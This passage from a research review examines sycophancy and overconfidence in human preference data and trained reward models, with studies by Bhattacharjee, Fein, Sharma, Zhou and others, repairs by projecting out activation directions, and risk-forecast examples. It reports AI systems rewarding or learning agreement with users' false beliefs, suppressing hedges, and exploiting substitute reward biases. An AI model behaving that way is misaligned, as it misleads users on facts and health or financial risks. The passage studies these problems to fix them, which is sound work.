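The overall direction doesn't depend on the choice of grader. The main results use Gemini 3 Flash Preview as the grader. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, respectively, the margins were 7.1 and 9.2 points in HH-RLHF, 10.2 and 9.2 in Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 and 3.4 in Community Alignment. Judgments of individual pairs were much less stable, with any two graders agreeing only 54% to 61% of the time on which response was more agreeable or whether the two were tied. Random errors of this kind tend to pull margins toward zero, so the raters' real preference may be somewhat stronger than the margins in the table.

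### When the user is wrong

Splitting the pairs by the user's claim gives a less tidy picture. These are some of the margins that Bhattacharjee and colleagues report, in percentage points:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
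| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement is strongest where agreement is often appropriate, which supports the researchers' reading. Chatbot Arena fits that reading less well, because its largest margin in the table is for invalid moral claims. The moral category includes cases like one in the researchers' example bank, where a user wants to post reviews from several fake accounts to ruin a negligent landlord's ratings. An assistant can sympathize with the grievance without endorsing the plan, but Chatbot Arena's voters tended to choose the more agreeable response to claims the grader judged invalid.

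The exact figure of 23.4 is somewhat uncertain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give no error ranges for these margins and required only that a category have more than 100 pairs. With about 100 pairs, chance alone could move a margin by more than ten points. The grader also gives each conversation the worst label among its claims. Since conversations averaged more than two claims, a response to an "invalid" example may be agreeing partly with things the user got right.

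The table of selected categories leaves out invalid factual claims, the closest match to the mistake about reheated rice. A separate breakdown for Community Alignment's American annotators includes them and shows a margin of +10.1. That figure is imprecise because it comes from 375 pairs, or about 125 original choices. Still, it suggests that the dataset contains some preference for agreeing with false claims, despite its tiny overall margin.

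The margin also varied with the user's attitude. For valid claims in Chatbot Arena, it was 21.8 points when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 13.4 when the user seemed open to it. For invalid claims from open users, it was −3.5, so people who invited correction may have slightly preferred it, but the corresponding margin in HH-RLHF was +6.7. The effect of the claim's stakes also varied by dataset.

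The flag for inappropriate agreement gives a more direct test. The grader flagged preferred responses more often than rejected ones, by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe these differences as slight. But in at least 80% of pairs, the grader flagged both responses or neither, so those pairs can't show whether raters prefer inappropriate agreement. When the grader flagged only one response, raters preferred it about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment.

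These are the study's closest match to mixed pairs, which determine the reward gap in Shapira and colleagues' theory. On this measure, the first two datasets contain a mild preference for sycophancy, which the two-point difference understates. The match is inexact because the flag also covers claims that are merely unsupported or contested, and the grader applies it more readily than people do.

Raters also penalized responses that inappropriately challenged the user. When only one response in a pair did this, it lost about 74% of the time in Chatbot Arena and about 60% in the other two datasets. So Chatbot Arena's voters disliked inappropriate challenges considerably more than they liked unwarranted agreement. Much of the overall preference for agreeable responses could come from this reasonable dislike.

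### Warmth, indirectness and accepted premises

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked in preference data for social sycophancy, a broader kind of sycophancy that they define as excessive protection of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. GPT-4o judged whether each response validated the user's feelings or perspective, whether it was indirect, and whether it accepted the user's framing without question.

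They compared preferred and rejected responses to 1,445 requests for advice from three datasets (LMSys, UltraFeedback and PRISM), and in 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF.

| Share of responses | Advice: preferred | Advice: rejected | HH-RLHF: preferred | HH-RLHF: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validate the user | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Are indirect | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accept the user's framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

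The differences in validation and indirectness are statistically significant, but they range from only one to six percentage points, much less than the differences between models and people. On another set of advice questions, the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested validated the user 72% of the time, compared with 22% for human advisers. Preference training might have amplified a small difference, or the models might have learned to validate people at some other stage. We can't determine which by comparing preferred and rejected responses.

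Cheng and colleagues found no significant difference in acceptance of the user's framing, the behavior closest to endorsing a false belief. Validation and indirectness may be harmless or even desirable. *FIGS* (2026), which introduces a rival test, objects that the validation measure responds to any acknowledgment of the user's feelings, including one that opens a correct and independent reply. Raters who like a kind sentence before a correction would therefore appear to reward sycophancy. The indirectness measure also counts hedging, so the preference for indirect responses seems to conflict with Sharma and colleagues' finding that raters favor assertive ones.

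UltraFeedback's ratings come from GPT-4, so the advice results don't reflect only human preferences. This study is stronger evidence that raters like a considerate manner than that they like being told falsehoods.

### From sensible choices to a bad habit

Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the possibility that a reward model could learn a general association between agreement and reward even if raters mostly reward agreement for good reasons. This could happen when a dataset contains many valid claims, which raters are right to validate.

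Suppose the user is right in 80 of every 100 comparisons, and raters pick the agreeing answer in 80% of those. In the other 20 the user is wrong, and raters pick the agreeing answer only 30% of the time. Raters then pick the agreeing answer in 64 + 6 = 70 of the 100 comparisons. A reward model that can't distinguish true claims from false ones would fit these choices by scoring agreement higher by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. It would add the same bonus when the user is wrong, even though fitting the raters' choices on those prompts alone would give a penalty of about 0.85.

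A reward model that can recognize false claims could learn both patterns and avoid the problem. The danger is greatest for mistakes it doesn't recognize, perhaps including the one about the toxin in the rice. Shapira and colleagues' assumption that each prompt's scores are independent would fail here, because what the model learned from prompts where the user was right would affect its scores on other prompts.

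The positive weight on agreement in Sharma and colleagues' regression doesn't by itself show that people prefer sycophantic answers. These imaginary raters would produce one too. If agreement and truthfulness were the only two features, a weight of 0.27 on agreement and 1.12 on truthfulness would reproduce their choices exactly. Agreement would then raise an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to 57%, all else being equal, even though these raters prefer the correction 70% of the time when the user is wrong. The actual weight on truthfulness was much smaller than 1.12, so HH-RLHF's raters were probably less discerning than these.

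Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the human choices but didn't train a model on them, so their analysis doesn't show whether reward models overgeneralize in this way. Their one training experiment used AI judges. They recommend using more representative annotators, and checking and reweighting the data so that pressure to agree isn't concentrated where users need correction. That seems sensible, but it may not be enough.

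Blank and colleagues concluded that the rise in OLMo 3's sycophancy couldn't have come from a general lesson that agreement is good. The training data contained only 11 examples in which a user corrected a fact, and none showed the assistant wrongly giving in. Removing up to 60,000 training pairs flagged by a detection method had little effect. Since OLMo 3's preference data didn't come from human raters, results might differ for human datasets.

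### What the comparison can't separate

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment's annotators may have been thinking more explicitly about values, while Chatbot Arena's voters picked whatever they personally liked. Their data can't establish this, or show that Community Alignment's way of collecting preferences produces better judgments, because the datasets differ in many other ways.

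The conversations differ between datasets. Factual claims appear in 92% of the HH-RLHF examples and 59% of the Community Alignment examples, while users' beliefs about themselves appear in 13% and 37%, respectively. Chatbot Arena has more invalid claims than HH-RLHF and the largest share of users who seem closed to disagreement. Comparing margins within one type of claim removes some of these differences, but two datasets' invalid moral claims may still have little in common.

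The datasets also differ in the responses they compare. Chatbot Arena usually pairs responses from two different models, which may vary more in agreeability. In Community Alignment, 70% of pairs were tied on agreeability, so annotators often had no more agreeable response to choose. Language doesn't seem to explain Community Alignment's small margin, which was still only +0.7 among the English examples.

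Chatbot Arena's voters judge responses to their own messages, so a voter may hold the belief that one of the responses corrects. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about shared misconceptions. But voters also choose whether to vote, and those who do may differ from paid annotators in other ways. To measure the effect of the collection method, researchers would have to randomly assign comparable raters to different methods and show them the same responses.

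All of these comparisons also depend on an AI grader's judgment of who was right. If the grader shares a misconception with the user and the rater, it will record the false claim as valid and the agreement as warranted. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that graders may miss the same factual errors as other models. Adding two more language models as graders offers limited protection, because all three may have learned the same mistake. These errors would understate how much human preferences favor sycophancy, particularly on questions where the popular answer is wrong.

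## Tests of trained reward models for agreement and confidence

Preference data alone can't show what a reward model has learned, so researchers can test the model directly by comparing its scores for answers that differ in one respect, such as whether they agree with the user. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models this way. When the user suggested a wrong answer, all five sometimes scored it above a right answer that they ranked first without the suggestion. Adding a few words of doubt to a right answer also often made it score below a wrong one.

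### An early test with persuasive answers

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model used to train Claude 2. Anthropic had trained that reward model on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. The team collected 266 misconceptions, about half from a benchmark of common falsehoods and a podcast about health myths, and the rest from GPT-4. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The reward model scored a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing answers as persuasive as possible, the team generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that another Anthropic reward model scored highest.

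The agreeing answer outscored the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually lost to the explained correction, but it still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions, which Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. Since the explanation made such a difference, the 95% figure may reflect a preference for full answers over curt ones as much as for agreement. The agreeing answers were also the best of thousands, so they are better evidence of what strong optimization might find than of how typical answers would score.

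Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. When the team used it to pick the best of up to 32 ordinary answers, the picks were less likely to adopt a wrong answer the user had suggested or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the assistant repeated users' mistakes about authorship more often and tailored its feedback more to their tastes.

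The team also scored the same answers after adding an opening exchange in which the user asks for truthful responses and the assistant acknowledges the request. The reward model then picked less sycophantic answers, so it could apparently detect some of the sycophancy that its ordinary scores failed to penalize.

### When the user suggests an answer

Fein and colleagues used shorter answers and stricter controls. They tested five reward models. Three came from the developer Skywork, including the one that led RewardBench 2, a standard test of how well reward models rank answers. The other two were a model from the Allen Institute for AI and an older one from the OpenAssistant project. The questions came from four multiple-choice collections covering school math, academic subjects, general knowledge and assorted reasoning tasks.

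Each reward model first scored the possible answers to a question with no suggestion from the user. The team kept only the questions where the right answer scored highest. They then added a line to the user's message, such as "I think the answer is 12", and scored the answers again.

A reward model that can't identify the right answer might reasonably give some weight to the user's opinion. The filter excludes these cases, and switching is less justified when the model ranks the right answer first without seeing that opinion.

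| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| OpenAssistant | 63% | 60% |

The ideal rates are 0% in the left-hand column and 100% in the right-hand column, which Fein and colleagues call "progressive sycophancy" although it measures warranted agreement. The AllenAI model favors agreement most clearly. It almost always scores the agreeing answer higher when the user's suggestion is right, and it also does so for most wrong suggestions. A score bonus for any agreement with the user would produce this pattern, because a wrong answer that agrees would outrank the right answer whenever the right answer's lead was smaller than the bonus.

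The OpenAssistant model's results are harder to interpret. The test used only questions on which the model had ranked the right answer first, yet when the user suggested that answer, the model ranked it first only 60% of the time. A preference for agreement can't explain this drop. In a separate test, the model picked right math answers over wrong ones only about half the time, so many of its original correct rankings were probably luck, and any change to the prompt could have changed them. Some of the other models' switches may have the same cause. Replacing the user's suggestion with an irrelevant sentence would show how many.

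A reward model's general quality only roughly predicts how often it favors wrong suggestions. The AllenAI model scores 80% on RewardBench 2 and the smallest Skywork model 70%, but the AllenAI model favored wrong suggestions more often. The training recipe seems to matter too, since the AllenAI model and Skywork-Llama-8B both build on Llama models of the same size but differ by 27 percentage points. Fein and colleagues didn't trace these differences to the preference data, so their results show that finished reward models have the bias but don't establish that it came from human raters.

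### Liking certainty and disliking doubt

A reward model might favor confident answers because it rewards emphatic certainty or because it penalizes expressions of doubt. A policy trained with it would learn to express emphatic certainty in the first case, but only to stop hedging in the second.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found evidence for the penalty. They tested the same OpenAssistant model on questions about national capitals, using 30 phrasings that language models often produce. On average, plain statements such as "It's Nouakchott" scored 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott" scored 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" scored −1.86. The scores therefore did not simply rise with the certainty expressed.

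Zhou and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in four datasets used to train this reward model, including Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 8% less often than emphatic ones and 9% less often than plain ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against doubt but not toward certainty.

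The data supports the first half of this conclusion better than the second. Raters also chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones, so emphasis did about as badly as hedging when compared with a plain statement. The evidence that raters especially dislike doubt comes mainly from comparisons between hedged and emphatic texts. The counts also don't control for other flaws in the hedged answers, which seem likely if models hedge more when they know less.

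The reward model had very large leanings where the raters had only small ones. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged statements means the plain one should win more than 99% of the time. The reward model may have amplified a weak pattern in its data, although one-line answers about capitals are unlike most of what it trained on.

A dislike of hedges could also explain why Sharma and colleagues found that raters favored "authoritative" answers. A plain answer sounds more authoritative than a hedged one, so authority would have a positive weight in the regression even if raters did not reward emphasis.

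A policy that stops hedging may mislead users nearly as much as one that sounds emphatic. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of answers to hard trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People chose to rely on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. They chose to look up hedged answers about 90% of the time.

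In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of stated confidence by comparing copies of the same answer. They appended a line such as "Confidence: 9" to chosen and rejected answers from the original RewardBench and explained the scale in the prompt. Each test compared a copy rated between 7 and 10 with a copy rated between 0 and 3. The reward models consistently favored the high-confidence copy, whether the answer was a chosen or a rejected one, as did a DPO-trained model judged by its implied reward. When the researchers gave the chosen answer low confidence and the rejected one high confidence, the models picked the rejected answer much more often than before.

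This design rules out differences in content, but because it compares only high confidence with low, it can't distinguish a reward for certainty from a penalty for doubt.

Leng and colleagues also proposed a remedy, which is to train the reward model further on copies of each comparison with confidence scores attached. With σ(d) standing for the Bradley-Terry probability at a score gap of d, the loss is

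loss = −ln σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − ln σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

The first term trains the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen answers, and the second to prefer low confidence on rejected ones. The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against the corrected reward model. Compared with ordinary training, this reduced the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on a set of math problems by 6.44 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points.

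The method's weakness is that it treats the chosen answer as correct. This works reasonably well for math, but if raters chose the answer that called the rice safe, this loss would teach the reward model to prefer that answer when it is stated with high confidence.

### When a hedge outweighs the right answer

Fein and colleagues compared confidence with correctness directly. They argue that a reward model capable of doing the task should rank four versions of an answer like this:

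r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

A reward model may score a correct answer lower for a needless hedge, but should still score it above a wrong answer. It should score a wrong answer higher with a hedge than without one, because the hedge warns the user that the answer may be wrong. The hedge in these tests was "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", followed by the answer.

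The reward models generally ranked wrong answers the wrong way around, scoring direct ones above hedged ones. Skywork-Llama-8B, the leaderboard's top model, scored the hedged wrong answer higher on about 1% of the math questions and at most 10% in any other collection. The OpenAssistant model did so on 27% to 39% of questions. The only exception was the AllenAI model on the general knowledge questions, where it scored the hedged version higher 63% of the time.

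The middle step often failed too. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the OpenAssistant model, whose accuracy was already low, to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On the math questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above the direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

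The penalty for hedging also barely depended on whether the reward model could identify the correct answer. On the academic questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time when it could identify that answer and 98.6% of the time when it couldn't. A policy trained against such scores would have almost no incentive to hedge selectively. Fein and colleagues compared hedged answers with plain ones, not emphatic ones, so their results, like the OpenAssistant scores in Zhou's test, point to a penalty for doubt rather than a reward for emphasis.

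### Projecting a bias out of the scores

Fein and colleagues repair the reward model by editing its activations. A reward model converts a prompt and answer into a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point h in a space with that many dimensions. A final layer then computes the score, usually as a weighted sum r = w·h + b. Fein and colleagues look for a direction in this space that encodes the bias and remove it from h before the final layer computes the score.

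To find the direction for hedging, the team took at least 500 questions from each collection and paired each answer with a hedged copy of itself. They averaged the activations of the hedged copies, subtracted the average for the direct ones, and scaled the result to length one to get a direction p. Since the two sets had the same questions and answers, the difference should represent little besides the hedge. They then replaced every h with

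h′ = h − α(p·h)p

where α sets the strength of the repair, and α = 1 removes everything along p. Substituting h′ into the weighted sum gives a new score of

r′ = r − α(p·h)(w·p)

The factor p·h measures how hedged an answer looks, and w·p measures how much the reward model normally adds or subtracts for hedging. The repair cancels the usual penalty in proportion to how hedged the answer looks. For example, if being right adds 1 point and hedging subtracts 2, a hedged correct answer scores −1, below the 0 for a direct wrong answer. With the hedging component removed, the correct answer scores 1 and the wrong answer still scores 0.

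The repair came close to this ideal. The average loss of accuracy from hedging a correct answer shrank from 22.6 points to between −3.6 and 1.8, depending on the model. On the math questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above the direct wrong one 68% of the time, up from 26.5%. On the academic questions, it scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged version 65% of the time when the answer was within its knowledge, but only 34% when it wasn't. The model evidently already contained some information about its own uncertainty, which the blanket penalty for hedging had hidden.

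The repair left average accuracy on RewardBench 2 unchanged at 70.1%. It also worked on the benchmark's more varied answers. In the 257 cases where it changed which answer scored highest, GPT-5.1 rated the new top answer 3.29 out of 10 for expressed uncertainty, compared with 2.40 for the old one.

Removing too much of the direction can do harm, though. In a related test, the team appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and measured how strongly the reward model's preference for higher confidence correlated with getting the question right. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, a full-strength repair raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For the AllenAI model, it lowered the correlation from 0.27 to 0.10, while a half-strength repair raised it to 0.33. When a reward model's judgments of confidence are already somewhat informative, the direction contains useful information as well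 as bias.

### Why the same repair fails for agreement

This problem is much worse for agreement. Fein and colleagues built the direction in the same way, from answers that matched the user's suggestion and answers that didn't. They then measured how often a wrong suggestion made each reward model err on questions it otherwise got right, and how often a right suggestion corrected it on questions it otherwise got wrong. The table averages their results over the four collections, weighting each equally.

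| Reward model | Gives in to a wrong suggestion: before → after | Corrected by a right suggestion: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 26% → 18% | 44% → 26% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29% → 24% | 39% → 27% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 46% → 35% | 47% → 26% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52% → 50% | 82% → 28% |
| OpenAssistant | 67% → 64% | 44% → 29% |

For every model, the repair reduced helpful corrections by more percentage points than it reduced harmful ones. The AllenAI model still followed wrong suggestions almost as often as before, but lost most of its ability to use correct ones.

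This happens because users are often right, so their suggestions are evidence about the correct answer. A reward model that is uncertain about an answer should therefore score the user's suggestion somewhat higher. Removing the agreement direction removes this increase whether the user is right or wrong. Hedging was easier to isolate because the team had added the same hedge to right and wrong answers, so it gave no information about whether an answer was correct.

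A better repair would need a direction that separates agreement with a mistake from agreement with the truth. Fein and colleagues looked for one by training a linear classifier on the activations and scoring it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier scored 0.81 to 1.00 at telling hedged answers from direct ones, and 0.52 to 0.56 after the team removed a single direction. For warranted and unwarranted agreement, it scored only 0.49 to 0.77 even before any removal. The two kinds of agreement are therefore hard to separate in the activations, at least with a linear method.

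Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, had more success with a similar method. They edit the final layer's weights w instead of the activations, which has the same effect on the score as projecting out a direction, but they choose the direction and strength differently. They train part of a network to track named attributes, including length, confidence, hedging and sycophancy, then find how the activations vary with each one. For each attribute, they pick the strongest edit that keeps the loss of accuracy on ordinary comparisons within a set limit. For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by their influence on the scores and combines the most relevant edits.

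Liu and colleagues then trained two small policies against a 7-billion-parameter reward model and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the answers for sycophancy. With the original reward model, the rating rose from 0.06 to 0.08 for one policy and from 0.06 to 0.11 for the other. With the edited reward model, it fell to 0.04 and 0.03, and answer quality held steady or improved.

This is encouraging because it measures what the policy learned, but it doesn't contradict Fein's result. The main evaluation covers sycophancy, wordiness and general quality, so it could miss a drop in the policies' willingness to agree with users who were right. The edits also covered several attributes at once, so the drop in sycophancy may be partly due to the edits for other attributes.

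Another option is to build the reward model from named qualities. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that scores answers against a rubric and learns a weight for each item. A language model, Gemma, produced the training labels by judging answers according to Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the reward model learned a positive weight for it. The paper proposes forbidding positive weights on undesirable qualities and negative weights on desirable ones. Penalizing sycophancy in this way made the scores less sensitive to the user's stated opinion. With this design, a developer can see a bad weight and fix it, but the rubric still has to distinguish sycophancy from warranted agreement.

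### Flattery, vagueness and jargon

The tests described so far measure whether reward models make mistakes about right and wrong answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models share people's tastes in style. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add one quality, such as jargon, and then rewrite the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites avoids mistaking the side effects of rewriting for the effect of the quality. They used 100 questions for each of five qualities, and three people judged each pair.

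The four reward models tested chose the vaguer answer about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of those pairs. In one example, people preferred an answer with a few specific technical claims, while the reward models chose one that covered many topics superficially. The reward models also chose the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people.

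Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of this to the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, raters had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer contained it. Yet people mostly disliked jargon when it was the main difference between two answers. Perhaps answers with jargon in the training data tended to be better for other reasons, and the reward models learned to score jargon itself highly.

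In the flattery tests, however, the reward models chose the more agreeable answer slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time. Language models acting as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose it 75% to 85% of the time. Developers often use AI judges to label preference data, and a dataset labeled this way could reward flattery much more than human raters would.

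Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the unwanted quality was marked as the worse one. The models' disagreement with people fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. For flattery it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, a change that could be due to chance. The researchers point out that the models already chose flattering answers less often than people did, so the training pushed them further from people's choices.

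These results are reassuring about a flattering manner but provide little evidence about false beliefs. The questions in the flattery test expressed opinions, for example about whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and the rewriting prompt asked for an answer that validated the user's perspective without going over the top. A reward model could score such answers as people do and still favor answers that agree with a user's false belief, such as one about reheated rice.

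### What multiple-choice tests leave out

A major advantage of multiple-choice questions is that everyone can agree on the right answer. But Fein and colleagues acknowledge that most of their tests cover only tasks with checkable answers, while many important tasks are open-ended.

Advice about the rice would run to a paragraph or more, and it could mislead without endorsing the user's claim. It might mention the toxin only after the reheating instructions, where it's easy to miss, or omit it without stating anything false. A test that compares "The answer is B" with "The answer is C" can't detect either problem. It also can't measure the effect of a persuasive explanation, which was large in Sharma's test, or of the emotional validation and indirect language that Cheng and colleagues found slightly more often in preferred answers to personal questions. When Shapira and colleagues scored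 longer answers, agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. That figure isn't comparable with Fein's rates, which count individual choices on questions the reward model had already got right.

The hedges are also artificial. A user who reads "I'm not entirely sure" doesn't learn what is uncertain or why. Good advice usually contains more specific hedges, for example that reheated rice is normally fine if it was refrigerated promptly but risky if it sat out overnight. A reward model might penalize the empty phrase and still reward the useful qualification. Fein's results don't show whether this happens, and it would be worth testing.

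Multiple-choice scores can miss a loss of accuracy and a rise in overconfidence. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against Skywork-Llama-8B, with a penalty for long answers. As they raised the penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. But on trivia questions that the model had to answer in its own words, accuracy fell from 56% to 41%, while its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty didn't cause these changes.

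Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting one bias pushes the policy toward exploiting another. Hedges add length, so a length penalty also discourages hedging. The penalty didn't significantly change how often the policy gave in to users.

They found a similar difference between formats for sycophancy itself. They examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people who had described a personal conflict online and whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. Open-ended answers that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. When the same models gave a simple verdict for or against, endorsement had no reliable link with length. A length penalty could therefore favor endorsement in open-ended advice, and a test based on verdicts would not detect this.

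Lamparth and colleagues also prove that testers can't tell from scores on a fixed set of answers whether a repair has worked, even if they know the true quality of every answer. The same repaired reward model can improve one policy and harm another, because the two start out writing different answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimizing at least two policies against the repaired model and checking their answers for changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. Fein and colleagues ran a best-of-64 test of this kind for their length repair, with mostly good results, but didn't run one for hedging. None of the 30 published repairs that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another.

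## Evidence on questions about risk

People who rate advice about risk often don't notice when it is bad. Whether they also prefer advice that agrees with the user is less clear, because the few relevant studies found conflicting results.

A good answer to a risk question gives some idea of how likely the harm is, how serious it would be, and what would change either. For rice left out overnight, it might explain that many people eat such rice without falling ill, that the toxin usually causes several hours of vomiting and rarely anything worse, and that the danger grows the longer the rice sits at room temperature.

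Raters can seldom judge an answer about risk on the spot. When the harm is rare, experience can mislead them: having often eaten leftover rice without getting sick can wrongly suggest that there is no risk. Many harms are also delayed, by hours for food poisoning and by decades for a bad pension choice. Few raters know how common drug side effects or investment losses are, so they can't tell whether "10%" is more accurate than "very unlikely".

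Bad answers can also be easy to overlook. In one example from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a user plans to borrow $50,000 to invest in cryptocurrency and, after the assistant objects, asks only for help finding a good loan rate. The sycophantic reply suggests lenders and drops the warning about the plan, though its facts may all be right. In another example, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and the sycophantic reply calls the science "complex and still debated". Reward models' penalty on hedges is harmful when a risk is uncertain, but a hedge can also support a false belief by treating a settled question as open.

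### Counting wins when the outcome is known

Raters may still choose badly when they can see what happened afterwards, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the true chance of falling ill from some food is 10%. Answer A says there is no risk, and answer B says the risk is 10%. Each comparison concerns one person who ate the food, and the rater picks the answer closer to the outcome, counting illness as 1 and no illness as 0.

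The person stays well nine times in ten, and in those cases A's forecast of 0 is closer to the outcome than B's forecast of 0.1. A therefore wins 90% of comparisons, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of ln 9, or about 2.2. If a policy starts out giving the two answers equally often, training on this gap makes it give A's answer 90% of the time at β = 1 and 99% at β = 2.

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, ranks the answers the other way. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. The expected scores are

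A: 0.9 × 0² + 0.1 × 1² = 0.10

B: 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

A beats B by only 0.01 each time the person stays well, but loses by 0.19 when the person falls ill. Counting wins ignores these margins, even though the raters have perfect hindsight.

The same thing happens at other levels of risk. When the chance of harm is below one half, a forecast of 0% wins most comparisons against any other forecast, and when it is above one half, a forecast of 100% does. Training on these choices would therefore push a policy towards saying that harm is either impossible or certain, even if no rater preferred confident answers.

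The Brier score also doesn't measure how bad the harm is. Suppose that A leads people to eat the food, B leads them to throw it away, and an illness is 50 times as bad as having to replace the food. The average harm is then 0.1 × 50 = 5 from following A and 1 from following B. In hindsight, though, A will still have been the better advice nine times in ten.

The Borda count result from *Distributional Preference Learning* applies here because the outcome affects the rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Bradley-Terry training ranks A first, whereas fitting numerical scores by least squares recovers each answer's average value. If the raters in the example reported squared errors instead of picking winners, a model fitted to those errors by least squares would rank B first. Delaying feedback until outcomes are known would therefore not fix this problem if raters still only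 picked winners.

The paper's own example concerns differences between people. A company trains a chatbot for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom are well off and prefer reading about other things to reading about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which helps most users slightly and hurts poorer ones badly. The same process could remove a safety warning that matters to one reader in ten.

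The proposed remedy is to learn a range of possible scores for each answer, so that a developer can mark down answers whose scores vary widely. In experiments on combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, this made the reward model much less likely to favor answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. This is encouraging for questions about risk, but the experiments didn't involve forecasts of harm.

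### What preference data shows at higher stakes

Perez and colleagues (2022) were among the first to test agreement with users on questions about danger, as part of a broader test. They described a user with certain views to a language model, then asked it a question on which people disagree. One set of questions came from a survey of natural language processing researchers that covered the dangers of AI. The preference models (the older name for reward models) favored answers that matched the user's views. But researchers disagree about how dangerous AI is, so the result doesn't show that the preference models would favor a false belief about a well-understood danger.

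Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide more recent and more direct evidence from preference datasets. Their grader separately labels how much harm would follow if the assistant wrongly agreed with the user and if it wrongly objected. It rates wrong agreement as high-stakes when significant harm is reasonably likely, such as a danger to health, a major financial loss or the reinforcement of a delusion.

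In Chatbot Arena, the margin in favor of the more agreeable response rose from 7.8 percentage points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes. In HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9, and in Community Alignment it stayed near zero, at 1.0 and 1.8.

The Chatbot Arena result is worrying because agreement is most dangerous when the stakes are high. But these margins include both users who were right and users who were wrong, so some of the agreement was warranted. Tone may also explain part of the result, since people may sound more upset or more certain when a lot is at stake, and raters tend to favor agreement more when the user seems closed to disagreement.

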